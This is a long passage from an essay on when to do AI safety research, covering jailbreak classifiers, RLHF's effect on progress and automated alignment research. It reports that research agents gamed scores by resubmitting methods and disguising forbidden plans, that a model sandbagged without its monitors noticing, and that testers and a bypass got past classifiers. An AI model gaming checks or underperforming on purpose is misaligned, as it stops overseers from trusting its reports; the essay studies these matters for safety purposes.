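Using himself as an example, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of world-changing AI within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, even after allowing for AI timelines. He adds that safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work now and is sometimes the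 larger effect.

Ord's calculation works less well for a safety property that scale would fix. A book loses its value if transformative AI arrives first, but a five-year research project on truthfulness also loses its value if better models become truthful enough in year three. The deadline for addressing a particular danger can also come long before transformative AI, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Projects that take years to produce results suit problems that scale won't solve, but projects on the other problems have to be short.

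### Does work on short timelines have more leverage?

In this debate, leverage is how much good a given amount of work does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. A planner should multiply it by the probability of that timeline. In 2020, Kokotajlo (writing as kokotajlod) asked in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* whether people should act as if timelines were short because safety would then be more neglected. He said at the time that he and his colleagues were very unsure of the answer.

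Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives rough numbers for three possible dates when AI fully automates AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. The benefit of work to prevent AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be if people stayed in control. Most arguments about leverage cover only the risk reduction.

Two of the organisation's researchers estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious mistakes in how society settles its values. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Their 2027 estimates differ by a factor of about five, but both rate 2035 highest, 29% and 54% above 2027. On these estimates,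 cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well make a substantial difference if powerful AI arrives soon, because few other people would be working on the problem. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. With more time, funders can build organisations, train staff and perhaps pay for AI workers. Forethought thinks the best opportunities for reducing takeover risk are in scenarios where powerful AI is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work aimed at the nearer end of that range and money at the further end. It also expects some work aimed at short timelines to stay valuable if timelines turn out to be long, because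 that work builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems.

The two researchers call some of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or doing the exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. The ranking of the three dates is therefore weak evidence, but the point about multiplying risk reduction by the value of the future doesn't depend on it.

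These estimates cover AI takeover as a whole and don't separate problems that scale would solve from those it wouldn't. If a safety property improves with capability, and powerful AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, better models and other researchers have eight more years to solve the problem. A single team would then add less by working on that property than by working on a problem that scale doesn't solve. Work on such a property therefore tends to matter more if powerful AI arrives in 2027, unless it arrives then because capability has risen so fast that the fix comes soon after.

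## What is gained, and risked, by preparing a fix early?

A project on a problem that scale would solve has to be short, but much of a safety project's time comes after the research succeeds. Lead time covers four steps. Researchers first find a method that works on some model, then test it on larger models and against people who try to defeat it. Engineers build it into products without making them too slow, expensive or annoying to use. Finally, other companies and their customers adopt it.

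### Where the time goes

In the January 2025 post on Windows on Theory, Barak illustrates the later steps with computer security. AI may become very good at finding software flaws, but that helps defenders only if they can send a repair to every affected device, with a digital signature that lets the device check that the repair came from its manufacturer. A device that can't receive updates keeps its flaw, however quickly someone finds it.

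His other example is MD5, a function that reduces any file to a short fingerprint, which people used to check files for tampering. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996 and practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Safer functions were available for most of those 24 years, so a lack of research didn't cause the delay.

Barak concludes that some safety work can't wait for AGI. He thinks developers need to collect data, build tests and put safeguards into training, everyday use and monitoring now, or they won't be able to use the ideas that AI scientists produce later.

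Better models should speed up the search for a method most, because a program can try many ideas and score each one. They help less with testing. A model can write attacks to test a new safeguard, but researchers can't test it on a larger model until someone has trained that model, and some failures are so rare that they appear only after many people have used the product. Building a safeguard into a product takes programming, which AI already does well, but it also depends on budgets, staff and customers' patience. Adoption depends mostly on other people's decisions. AI could now rewrite much of the old software that relied on MD5, but someone at each company would still have to approve the change and pay for it.

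Suppose the electricity company needs six months to find a fix for the false reports, three to test it, four to build it into the agents' software and five to install it across the grid, or 18 months in all. If the company starts now, the fix is ready just as the agents take over the controls in month 18. If it waits until month 12, when better models can find a method ten times as fast, the search takes less than three weeks. The other steps still take a year, so the fix arrives almost seven months after the handover.

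The company could also split the work. It could spend the first year on the parts that don't depend on the method, such as a secure way to update the agents remotely, records that compare their reports with what engineers later found, and a team to respond to alarms. If that covered everything except the search and the tests, the fix would be ready in month 16. If it covered only half of the nine months of building and installing, the fix would arrive in month 20, two months late but more than four months sooner than if the company had waited.

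### A safeguard built before anyone required it

Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological weapons went through all four steps, and the company started work on them before it knew whether it needed them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to guard a chatbot with classifiers, separate models that look for forbidden content. The researchers write a list of plain-language rules, called a constitution, about what the chatbot may discuss. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds, which the researchers translate and reword for variety. They train one classifier on users' messages and another on the chatbot's answers. After each word or piece of a word, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete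 answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, the researchers change the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (3 February 2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question on a subject. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and added a lot of computation, so the team built a version that used less computing power.

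In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, 86% succeeded against the chatbot alone and 4.4% against the chatbot with the version of the classifiers that used less computing power. This one safeguard halved the success rate more than four times over, with no change to the chatbot itself. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

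In human testing, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, not the classifier. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The defences held for five days. On the last two days, four people got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000 and had a list of weaknesses to work on before it used the classifiers to protect a real product.

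Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below that threshold to go without them. After launching it, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to give its next most advanced model the protections whether or not the model needed them. It wanted to have them ready in time and to begin the repeated revisions it expected to make.

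Anthropic announced the protections on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). That was 108 days after the post about the method, though human testing had begun in 2024. Much of the work in between was on the product. Anthropic made the classifiers block fewer harmless requests and set up a process for exempting vetted users. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and prepared to retrain the classifiers within days to weeks of a discovery. Its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, also describes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's parameters, which a thief could run without the classifiers.

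Slower programs also search stored conversations for signs of misuse that the classifiers missed. Barak argues that for the most dangerous uses detection matters more than refusal, because someone has to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection with every question. The experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the ways AI could help with such weapons involve long projects and repeated questions. If monitors had only a 1% chance of spotting each dangerous question, independently of the others, they would have about an 87% chance of noticing someone who asked 200.

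Anthropic released Opus 4 with the protections before it had established that the model needed them. The company notes that this takes longer to determine as models approach a threshold, so a developer that waits for a firm answer uses up the time it needs to prepare. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic paid for some extra computing power and refused some legitimate questions unnecessarily. But releasing it without the protections would have opened an exposure gap on the first day if it was above the threshold.

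The first version didn't last long. Further testing found two broad kinds of attack that still worked against it, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper published in January 2026, presented a new design. In the new version one classifier judges the question and answer together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. To bring the cost down, the team put a cheap check in front of it. The check reads signals that the chatbot computes anyway while it writes, and sends only suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier. These are the results that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and the earlier post report:

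| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Time people spent attacking it | About 3,700 hours, in the public test | More than 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None |

The fall in cost is large, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of progress. If attackers found one every 3,700 hours on average, they would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Participants in the public test also had an easier job because they could see how close they were from an automatic grader. Better evidence is that testers found only one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate for any system Anthropic has tested.

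Newer models contributed to this. The stronger classifier in the second generation started from Claude Haiku 4.5, while the one in the 2025 automated tests started from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models may soon do more of the research too. Anthropic reports that Claude, working on its own, found ways to improve models' scores on benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure without making the models less capable. But the second generation also used lessons from attacks on the first, which the team had because it started early.

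Some other companies have built classifiers for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026. Users of open-weight models can leave such classifiers out.

In June 2026 Anthropic had to revise a classifier in a hurry. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that block help with hacking, after doubling the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Amazon researchers found a way past them. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine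 programming. Anthropic maintains that several older models could already do everything the bypass exposed, but people who relied on Fable 5 still lost access to it for more than two weeks.

### When a safety method speeds up AI

Anthropic's classifiers cost money and irritate some customers. Other safety methods make a product more attractive, which can speed up the arrival of the systems they were meant to make safe. The best-known dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the best of several answers a model gives to the same question. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

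Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, mostly at OpenAI. After OpenAI's first RLHF project was a surprising success in 2017, he planned to finish a version for language models by the middle of 2018, but his colleagues didn't complete their first project of that kind until 2019. He says his timetable was about 2.5 times too optimistic. If the electricity company's 12-month project also took 2.5 times as long as planned, the fix would arrive a year after the handover.

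Researchers applied RLHF to language models about three years before ChatGPT made the method famous. OpenAI released GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, without RLHF in 2020. ChatGPT, which used RLHF, came out in November 2022, and by 2023 the method was a key part of training for GPT-4 and Claude.

Christiano defends the work mainly by pointing to what researchers learned from it. He thinks it is hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems without solving the basic ones first. Building the method let researchers test their predictions about what would go wrong, and taught them how to turn a theoretical idea into something that works. More ambitious proposals for supervising very capable AI use the same ingredients, especially learning from judgements that are expensive to collect. One of these proposals is debate, in which AI systems argue with one another and a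 person judges the argument.

He doesn't accept that RLHF did much to speed up dangerous AI. He thinks training on good example conversations worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He argues that avoiding it would also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. He compares holding it back to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn voters against new ones. He guesses that his own involvement brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

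A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* said that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also worried about the number of companies entering the field, because AI would be harder to regulate with two companies that large committed to it.

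Christiano at first rejected the $10 billion figure, but accepted it as likely once it was clear that the critic was counting total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of the ChatGPT money would go directly into building AGI. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. Both estimates are guesses, and they are not very far apart.

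The disagreement about alternatives is harder to settle. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly with users that the critic thought it would fail as a product. If Microsoft trained it on example conversations without RLHF, that would be evidence that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. But another commenter had only guessed that Microsoft trained it this way. Christiano thought GPT-3's successors were simply much stronger than the models behind earlier chatbots.

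Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway applies to the benefits as well as the harm. If safety researchers brought the method forward by a year, the field learned from it and companies earned money from it a year sooner. The critic noticed the same tension, recalling that people had defended working on RLHF by saying it might not happen without them.

### Comparing the two shifts

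Early work on a safety property reduces exposure only if it brings the fix forward by more than it brings the deadline forward. Suppose the work makes the property reach the required level a months sooner, and makes companies start to rely on the systems b months sooner. If there was already an exposure gap of W months, it becomes

W − (a − b),

or zero if that number is negative. In the grid example, W is 33 months, and research that halves today's rate of false reports brings the default date forward by eight months. More truthful agents might also persuade the company to hand over the controls earlier than month 18. These are the results, with the chance of disaster still at 5% a year:

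| Handover moves forward by | Exposure gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 25 months | 9.7% |
| 4 months | 29 months | 11.2% |
| 8 months | 33 months | 12.7% |
| 12 months | 37 months | 14.1% |

If the research makes the handover happen eight months earlier, it does not improve safety, and if the handover happens twelve months earlier, the research has made things worse. The eight-month case could easily happen. Without the research, the agents would take over in month 18 with a failure rate of 1.7%. If the managers hand over the controls as soon as the rate falls to 1.7%, and the research halves today's rate, the handover happens exactly eight months earlier. The company gets useful agents sooner, but the exposure gap is as long as before.

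Research that doubles the speed of improvement still helps in that situation. The agents reach 1.7% in month 9 and 0.1% in month 25, so the gap shrinks from 33 months to 16 and the risk falls from 12.7% to 6.6%. If the handover had stayed at month 18, the risk would have fallen to 3.0%. More than a third of the benefit is lost because the managers hand over earlier when the agents improve faster.

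An early fix wouldn't bring the handover date forward if the company were only following its competitors or waiting for a regulator. It is most likely to do so when it improves a property that customers notice and pay for, such as truthfulness. Ren and colleagues found that truthfulness was also one of the properties most closely tied to capability. Work on problems that scale would solve is therefore probably more likely than other safety work to bring the date forward.

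*Safety and General Capabilities*, a short textbook chapter, advises researchers to choose work that advances safety more than capability. Its example is a model with better reasoning, which may avoid harmful answers more reliably but also be better at deceiving people. Direct work on truthfulness can meet this standard if it teaches a model to admit ignorance without making it know more, though customers may like the result as much as a model that does know more.

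Faster AI progress also affects safety projects unrelated to the method that caused it. Suppose a team working on jailbreaks was going to finish two months after its deadline and cannot speed up. If ChatGPT's release brought every deadline forward by 8 to 16 weeks, as the critic estimated, the team will now finish about four to six months late. On Christiano's estimate, it will be less than three months late. The delay would not grow for a safety property that improves purely with capability, because the fix would come sooner too.

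A company can remove the conflict for itself by committing to release a model only when the fix is ready. By 2025 Anthropic had committed not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Having the classifiers ready may have allowed it to release Opus 4 sooner, but it also meant the protection was in place on the day of release. Such a rule works only if the safeguards are as good as the company thinks, and it doesn't stop competitors from releasing similar models without them.

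### Will a fix for today's models work on the next ones?

A team that starts early has to test its fix on models that will soon be out of date. Barak expects AGI to be, to a significant extent, a scaled-up version of current models, so what researchers learn from today's models should still apply. By the same reasoning, he doubts that an approach with no sign of working on today's models will work on future ones.

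RLHF's history supports the first of these claims better than the second. The method carried over from small models to GPT-4. But when Christiano and a colleague tried it on a small language model in 2017, the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team that stopped at that point would have dropped a method that later became standard.

The follow-up methods took even longer. Christiano expected debate, and related methods that break a hard question into easier parts, to give interesting results with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he admits that they needed models about 100 times larger. He considers this the best argument that the early work had little impact. Most of the methods that were supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working later, so researchers could have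 waited and meanwhile studied approaches that work at a smaller scale.

A fix that works now can also fail later. RLHF depends on people recognising good answers, so as models take on work that people can't check, training may reward answers that merely look right. Christiano expected simple versions of the method to run into this problem and possibly become unworkable, but he wasn't sure whether that would happen before or after AI had transformed society. Leike described the same weakness when he warned that current methods rely on researchers being able to understand what models produce.

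Safeguards that sit outside the model are easier to reuse on new models. Anthropic tested the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before using them to guard Opus 4, and the second generation later guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second generation's low-compute check is harder to reuse because it relies on one model's internal signals, so engineers have to refit it for each new model. Classifiers also need updating because attackers change their methods even when the model stays the same. Anthropic found that retraining on examples of a new jailbreak gave strong protection against similar attacks but weaker protection against unfamiliar ones.

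The risk of preparing a fix early depends on how quickly a team can repair it if it fails. Suppose the electricity company can have a fix ready in month 18, with only a 60% chance of working on the agents in use by then. On average, this fix removes about 20 months of the 33-month gap. If the company starts later, with agents closer to the ones it will use, the fix is ready in month 24, has a 90% chance of working, and removes about 24 months on average. Starting later is better if the company gets only one attempt. But if it starts early and can repair a failed fix in six months, it removes about 30 months on average, provided that the repair works.

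Anthropic's record gives some idea of how long repairs take. It trained a new classifier for the narrow bypass of Fable 5 in 18 days or less, and its second-generation design appeared about 11 months after the first. If a repair took the electricity company 11 months, starting early would still cut exposure by more than 28 months on average, though the company would pay for the work twice if the first version failed.

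## Why not wait for better models to do the research?

The electricity company could avoid paying twice for its early fix by leaving the research to a later model that would do it faster and more cheaply. Some AI researchers propose the same for much of alignment research.

### What waiting would save

Part of the case for waiting is cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an AI agent doing safety research at about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the processors that run their experiments.

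Some problems also appear only in stronger systems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that many of the company's most serious concerns might arise only with AI close to human level, and that it would be hard to make progress on them without such systems. It adds that some safety methods work only on large models, including debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on a written list of principles. Ord's "nearsightedness" describes the same difficulty when the problems are further in the future.

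Events since then have partly supported this. Anthropic's examples of speculative problems included systems clever enough to understand their place in the world and to deceive people. By 2026, Astra was noting in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it could do badly on purpose without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Researchers who had only the models of early 2023 would probably have had much less of this behaviour to study. But the case for waiting any longer is now weaker, because systems that show these problems exist. Anthropic decided in 2023 to build large models and study them rather than wait, while accepting that this might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

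A forum post from about 2022, *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, makes a similar point from the writer's own experience. The writer gave up working on AI strategy because every conclusion depended on guesses about what AGI would look like. The writer also points out that safety research on language models couldn't have begun before language models existed. One commenter replied that waiting for progress is like having all the safety researchers hibernate for some years and then resume work, when they would do better to work during those years and continue afterwards.

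The hibernation comparison holds only if the researchers have nothing else to do. A team that leaves truthfulness for later can spend the time on a problem that better models won't solve, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

Early work can also become obsolete. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people can't easily answer with a web search. Its creators hoped it would support research on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't fully check themselves. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' GPQA scores had a 77.7% correlation with general capability. The correlation was 88.8% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages that oversight researchers also used. A safety team that had spent two years raising scores on either test would have been competing with every company building a bigger model.

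However, better models surpassed the scores without solving the problem of oversight. A model can answer GPQA questions correctly without giving non-experts a way to tell when it is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) still listed scalable oversight as one of two leading ways to make AI reliable at research that people can't easily check.

### When should the project start?

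In their 1999 paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when delaying a long computation would finish it sooner. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. Under that assumption, someone with a 40-month calculation could wait two years, buy a faster computer and finish at about the same time as someone who had started at once. A shorter delay would have finished the job sooner than either.

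Their formula also works for research. Let L be the time a project would take with today's tools, d the time in which research speed doubles, and s the month in which the team starts. If the team has to keep the tools it starts with, it finishes in month

s + L × 2^(−s/d).

Each month of waiting costs a month, but it also makes the remaining project shorter. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it shortens the project by more than it costs. The two are equal when the project has shrunk to d/ln 2 months, so the best starting date is

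s = d × log₂(L × ln 2 / d).

If research speed doubles every eight months, a project that would take 24 months at today's speed should start about 8.5 months from now to finish soonest. The work then takes another 11.5 months and ends in month 20, four months earlier than if the team had started at once.

The result is different if the team can switch to better tools during the project. Its speed then doubles every eight months while it works, and if it starts now it finishes in month

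d × log₂(1 + L × ln 2 / d),

which is about month 13.

| Start | Team keeps the tools it starts with | Team adopts better tools as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 24 | Month 13 |
| Month 8.5 | Month 20 | Month 16 |

A team that can adopt new tools always finishes sooner if it starts sooner, so waiting leads to an earlier finish only when early work can't carry over. If half of it carries over, a team that starts now and switches to the new tools in month 8.5 finishes in month 18, just in time for the agents to take over in the grid example.

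Waiting does save labour, though. The team that starts now and adopts better tools works for 13 months, while the team that starts in month 8.5 works for only eight and finishes about three and a half months later. If the deadline is month 18, both finish in time, and the second team has had 8.5 months for other work. A company whose deadline is month 14 would miss it by waiting that long.

The calculation also depends on research getting faster. With the 1999 paper's doubling time of 18 months, any project shorter than 26 months should start at once. If the team waits 8.5 months and the tools don't improve, it finishes in month 32 instead of month 24. *Simulations* (2012), an article on computer simulation, describes Moore's law, the trend behind these doublings, as an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

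Better models may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose 12 of the 24 months go to testing, installation and persuading customers, and better models don't shorten these steps. The best delay then falls from 8.5 months to about two weeks, even for a team that has to keep the tools it starts with.

Most safety projects seem closer to the right-hand column of the table. A team can give its code, test questions and records of past failures to a better model as soon as one comes out. The methods Christiano hoped to build on RLHF are the best example of the left-hand column. Most of them didn't work well until models were much larger, so the early work was worth less because the tools weren't good enough to show whether the idea worked.

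### How much of this research can AI already do?

AI agents can already do some safety research, and they do best when a test can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers.

Chen and colleagues assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten common AI failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, prompt injection and hallucination. The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model of about two to seven billion parameters for roughly 30 minutes on one processor. Separate software then scored the model, and the agents posted the result where the others could read it. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

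Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. If a method closed 40% of the gap on two kinds of jailbreak and none on a third, it scored zero, although the ordinary average would be 27%. This kept the agents from earning a high score by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

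The best methods improved on the original model for all ten failures, on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had already co-written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues turned the ideas into code and tested them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

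The comparison favoured the agents in two ways. The people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't improve them, while the agents could try many times. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the top score would still be roughly eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

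The gains were also small compared with what the grid company needs. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Cutting the company's false reports by 29% would bring them from 8% to about 5.7%. That is about half of one halving, and the company needs more than six halvings. Half an hour of training on one processor is very little, so a larger effort could go further.

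A second experiment was closer to what AI companies do. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and brought Opus to 65% on a behavioural test covering the ten failures. The version that Anthropic released, after full training, scored 72%. This result strongly supports the argument that a company can leave this work to its models. But it covers only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

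Agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 monitored attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the attempts that the monitor caught became a reported method, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they did.

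Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran Opus 4.8, the model in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra computing power for experiments. They had to write a paper on each question that was good enough for the conference, and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed it.

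Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving them scores of two and one out of six. The agents had managed all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough. They added caveats to their claims but never started over, although both had more than half of their model budget left.

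Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures. That agent also ran out of money after just over two days.

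Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, so the difference probably comes mainly from the task. The sycophancy agents received a score after every attempt, while the persona agent had to judge whether it was making progress. A company can therefore reasonably leave some work on well-measured failures to AI now. Someone still has to build the measurements, and Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. People can build tests early and hand them over, though GPQA shows that tests go out of date too.

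### Mistakes that reviewers would miss

Better models may learn to handle open questions. But Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think handing over the research could still fail, even if the AI isn't secretly working against its developers.

One plan is for each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. At every step, someone has to combine all the evidence into an overall judgement of whether the next model is safe to use. Parts of that job have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. Researchers can't find out whether a powerful model is safe by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they test substitutes, such as honesty in ordinary conversations, and then judge how much the results mean.

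The evidence may also overlap. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000 if the tests are independent, but one in ten if a shared flaw makes them fail together. Three research agents built on the same model are more likely to share a flaw than three people who trained in different places.

Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI can also make errors unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in safety research the first sign could be a dangerous model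 already in use.

Researchers can use more AI to check AI's work, as Chen and colleagues partly did. One monitor read each agent's code before it ran, another compared the code with the agent's written description, and the agent had to finish that description before it saw any results. These checks suit a project with a score at the end. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer built into the agents' own software never accepted a draft, which might mean that AI can recognise bad research before it can do good research. But one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both final papers were bad, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one.

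Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could train AI on tasks that people can check and measure how reliably the skill transfers to tasks that they can't, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Neither works well enough yet. A company that plans to wait for AI to do the research needs this work finished before it can trust the AI's results, so it makes little sense to postpone this work.

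### Will the help arrive in time?

In a January 2025 post on Windows on Theory, Barak doubts the plan of building an AI at least as good as an expert at AI research, using it to solve alignment, and only then deploying safe AGI. This plan assumes a pause between building that AI and deploying powerful agents. Barak expects no such pause, because AI improves unevenly and many companies put each new ability to use as soon as they have it. He thinks AI will already be part of many systems that could do great harm by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists.

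The events of 2026 fit his prediction. The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents came before Chen and colleagues published their results in August, and those results covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

A company can pause on its own, as Anthropic did when it at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. This limits customers' access, but the developer's own staff still use the model. Open models also catch up in hacking skill within months, so one company can give the world only a fairly short pause.

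Barak also thinks that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety. He expects protection to come from many imperfect layers, as it does in computer security, and from repeated experiments on honesty, monitoring and following instructions. He adds that an AI scientist has to browse the web and use other people's software, which gives attackers ways to mislead it. The automated researcher therefore needs to resist manipulation itself, so a company can't leave it to discover how.

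Barak's argument about the single idea is weaker as a case against automation. If progress comes from hundreds of small experiments, agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study may be well suited to the work, since they tried about 150 methods for each failure. Barak expects AI to make safety researchers much more productive. Some people go further and say that current models are aligned well enough to take over the research. He disagrees in his March 2026 post on Windows on Theory, partly because companies keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including research into stronger models.

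AI may speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, before it speeds up safety research. One forecaster rated five areas of each on seven factors, such as how clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how much the work depends on new ideas. On a ten-point scale of how easily AI could speed up the work, safety averaged 5.2 and capabilities 6.5. The forecaster expects most capabilities research to become ten times faster before most safety research does. If the gap were two years, capabilities research would make 20 years of progress at today's speed while safety research made two.

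The ratings combine one person's judgement with the answers of several chatbots, and the forecaster calls them highly uncertain. They also vary within each group. Testing models for dangerous abilities scored 5.9 and work on controlling untrustworthy AI scored 5.8, both higher than the 5.4 for improving pre-training algorithms. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of a model's training, and it needs enormous computing power, which extra AI workers can't supply.

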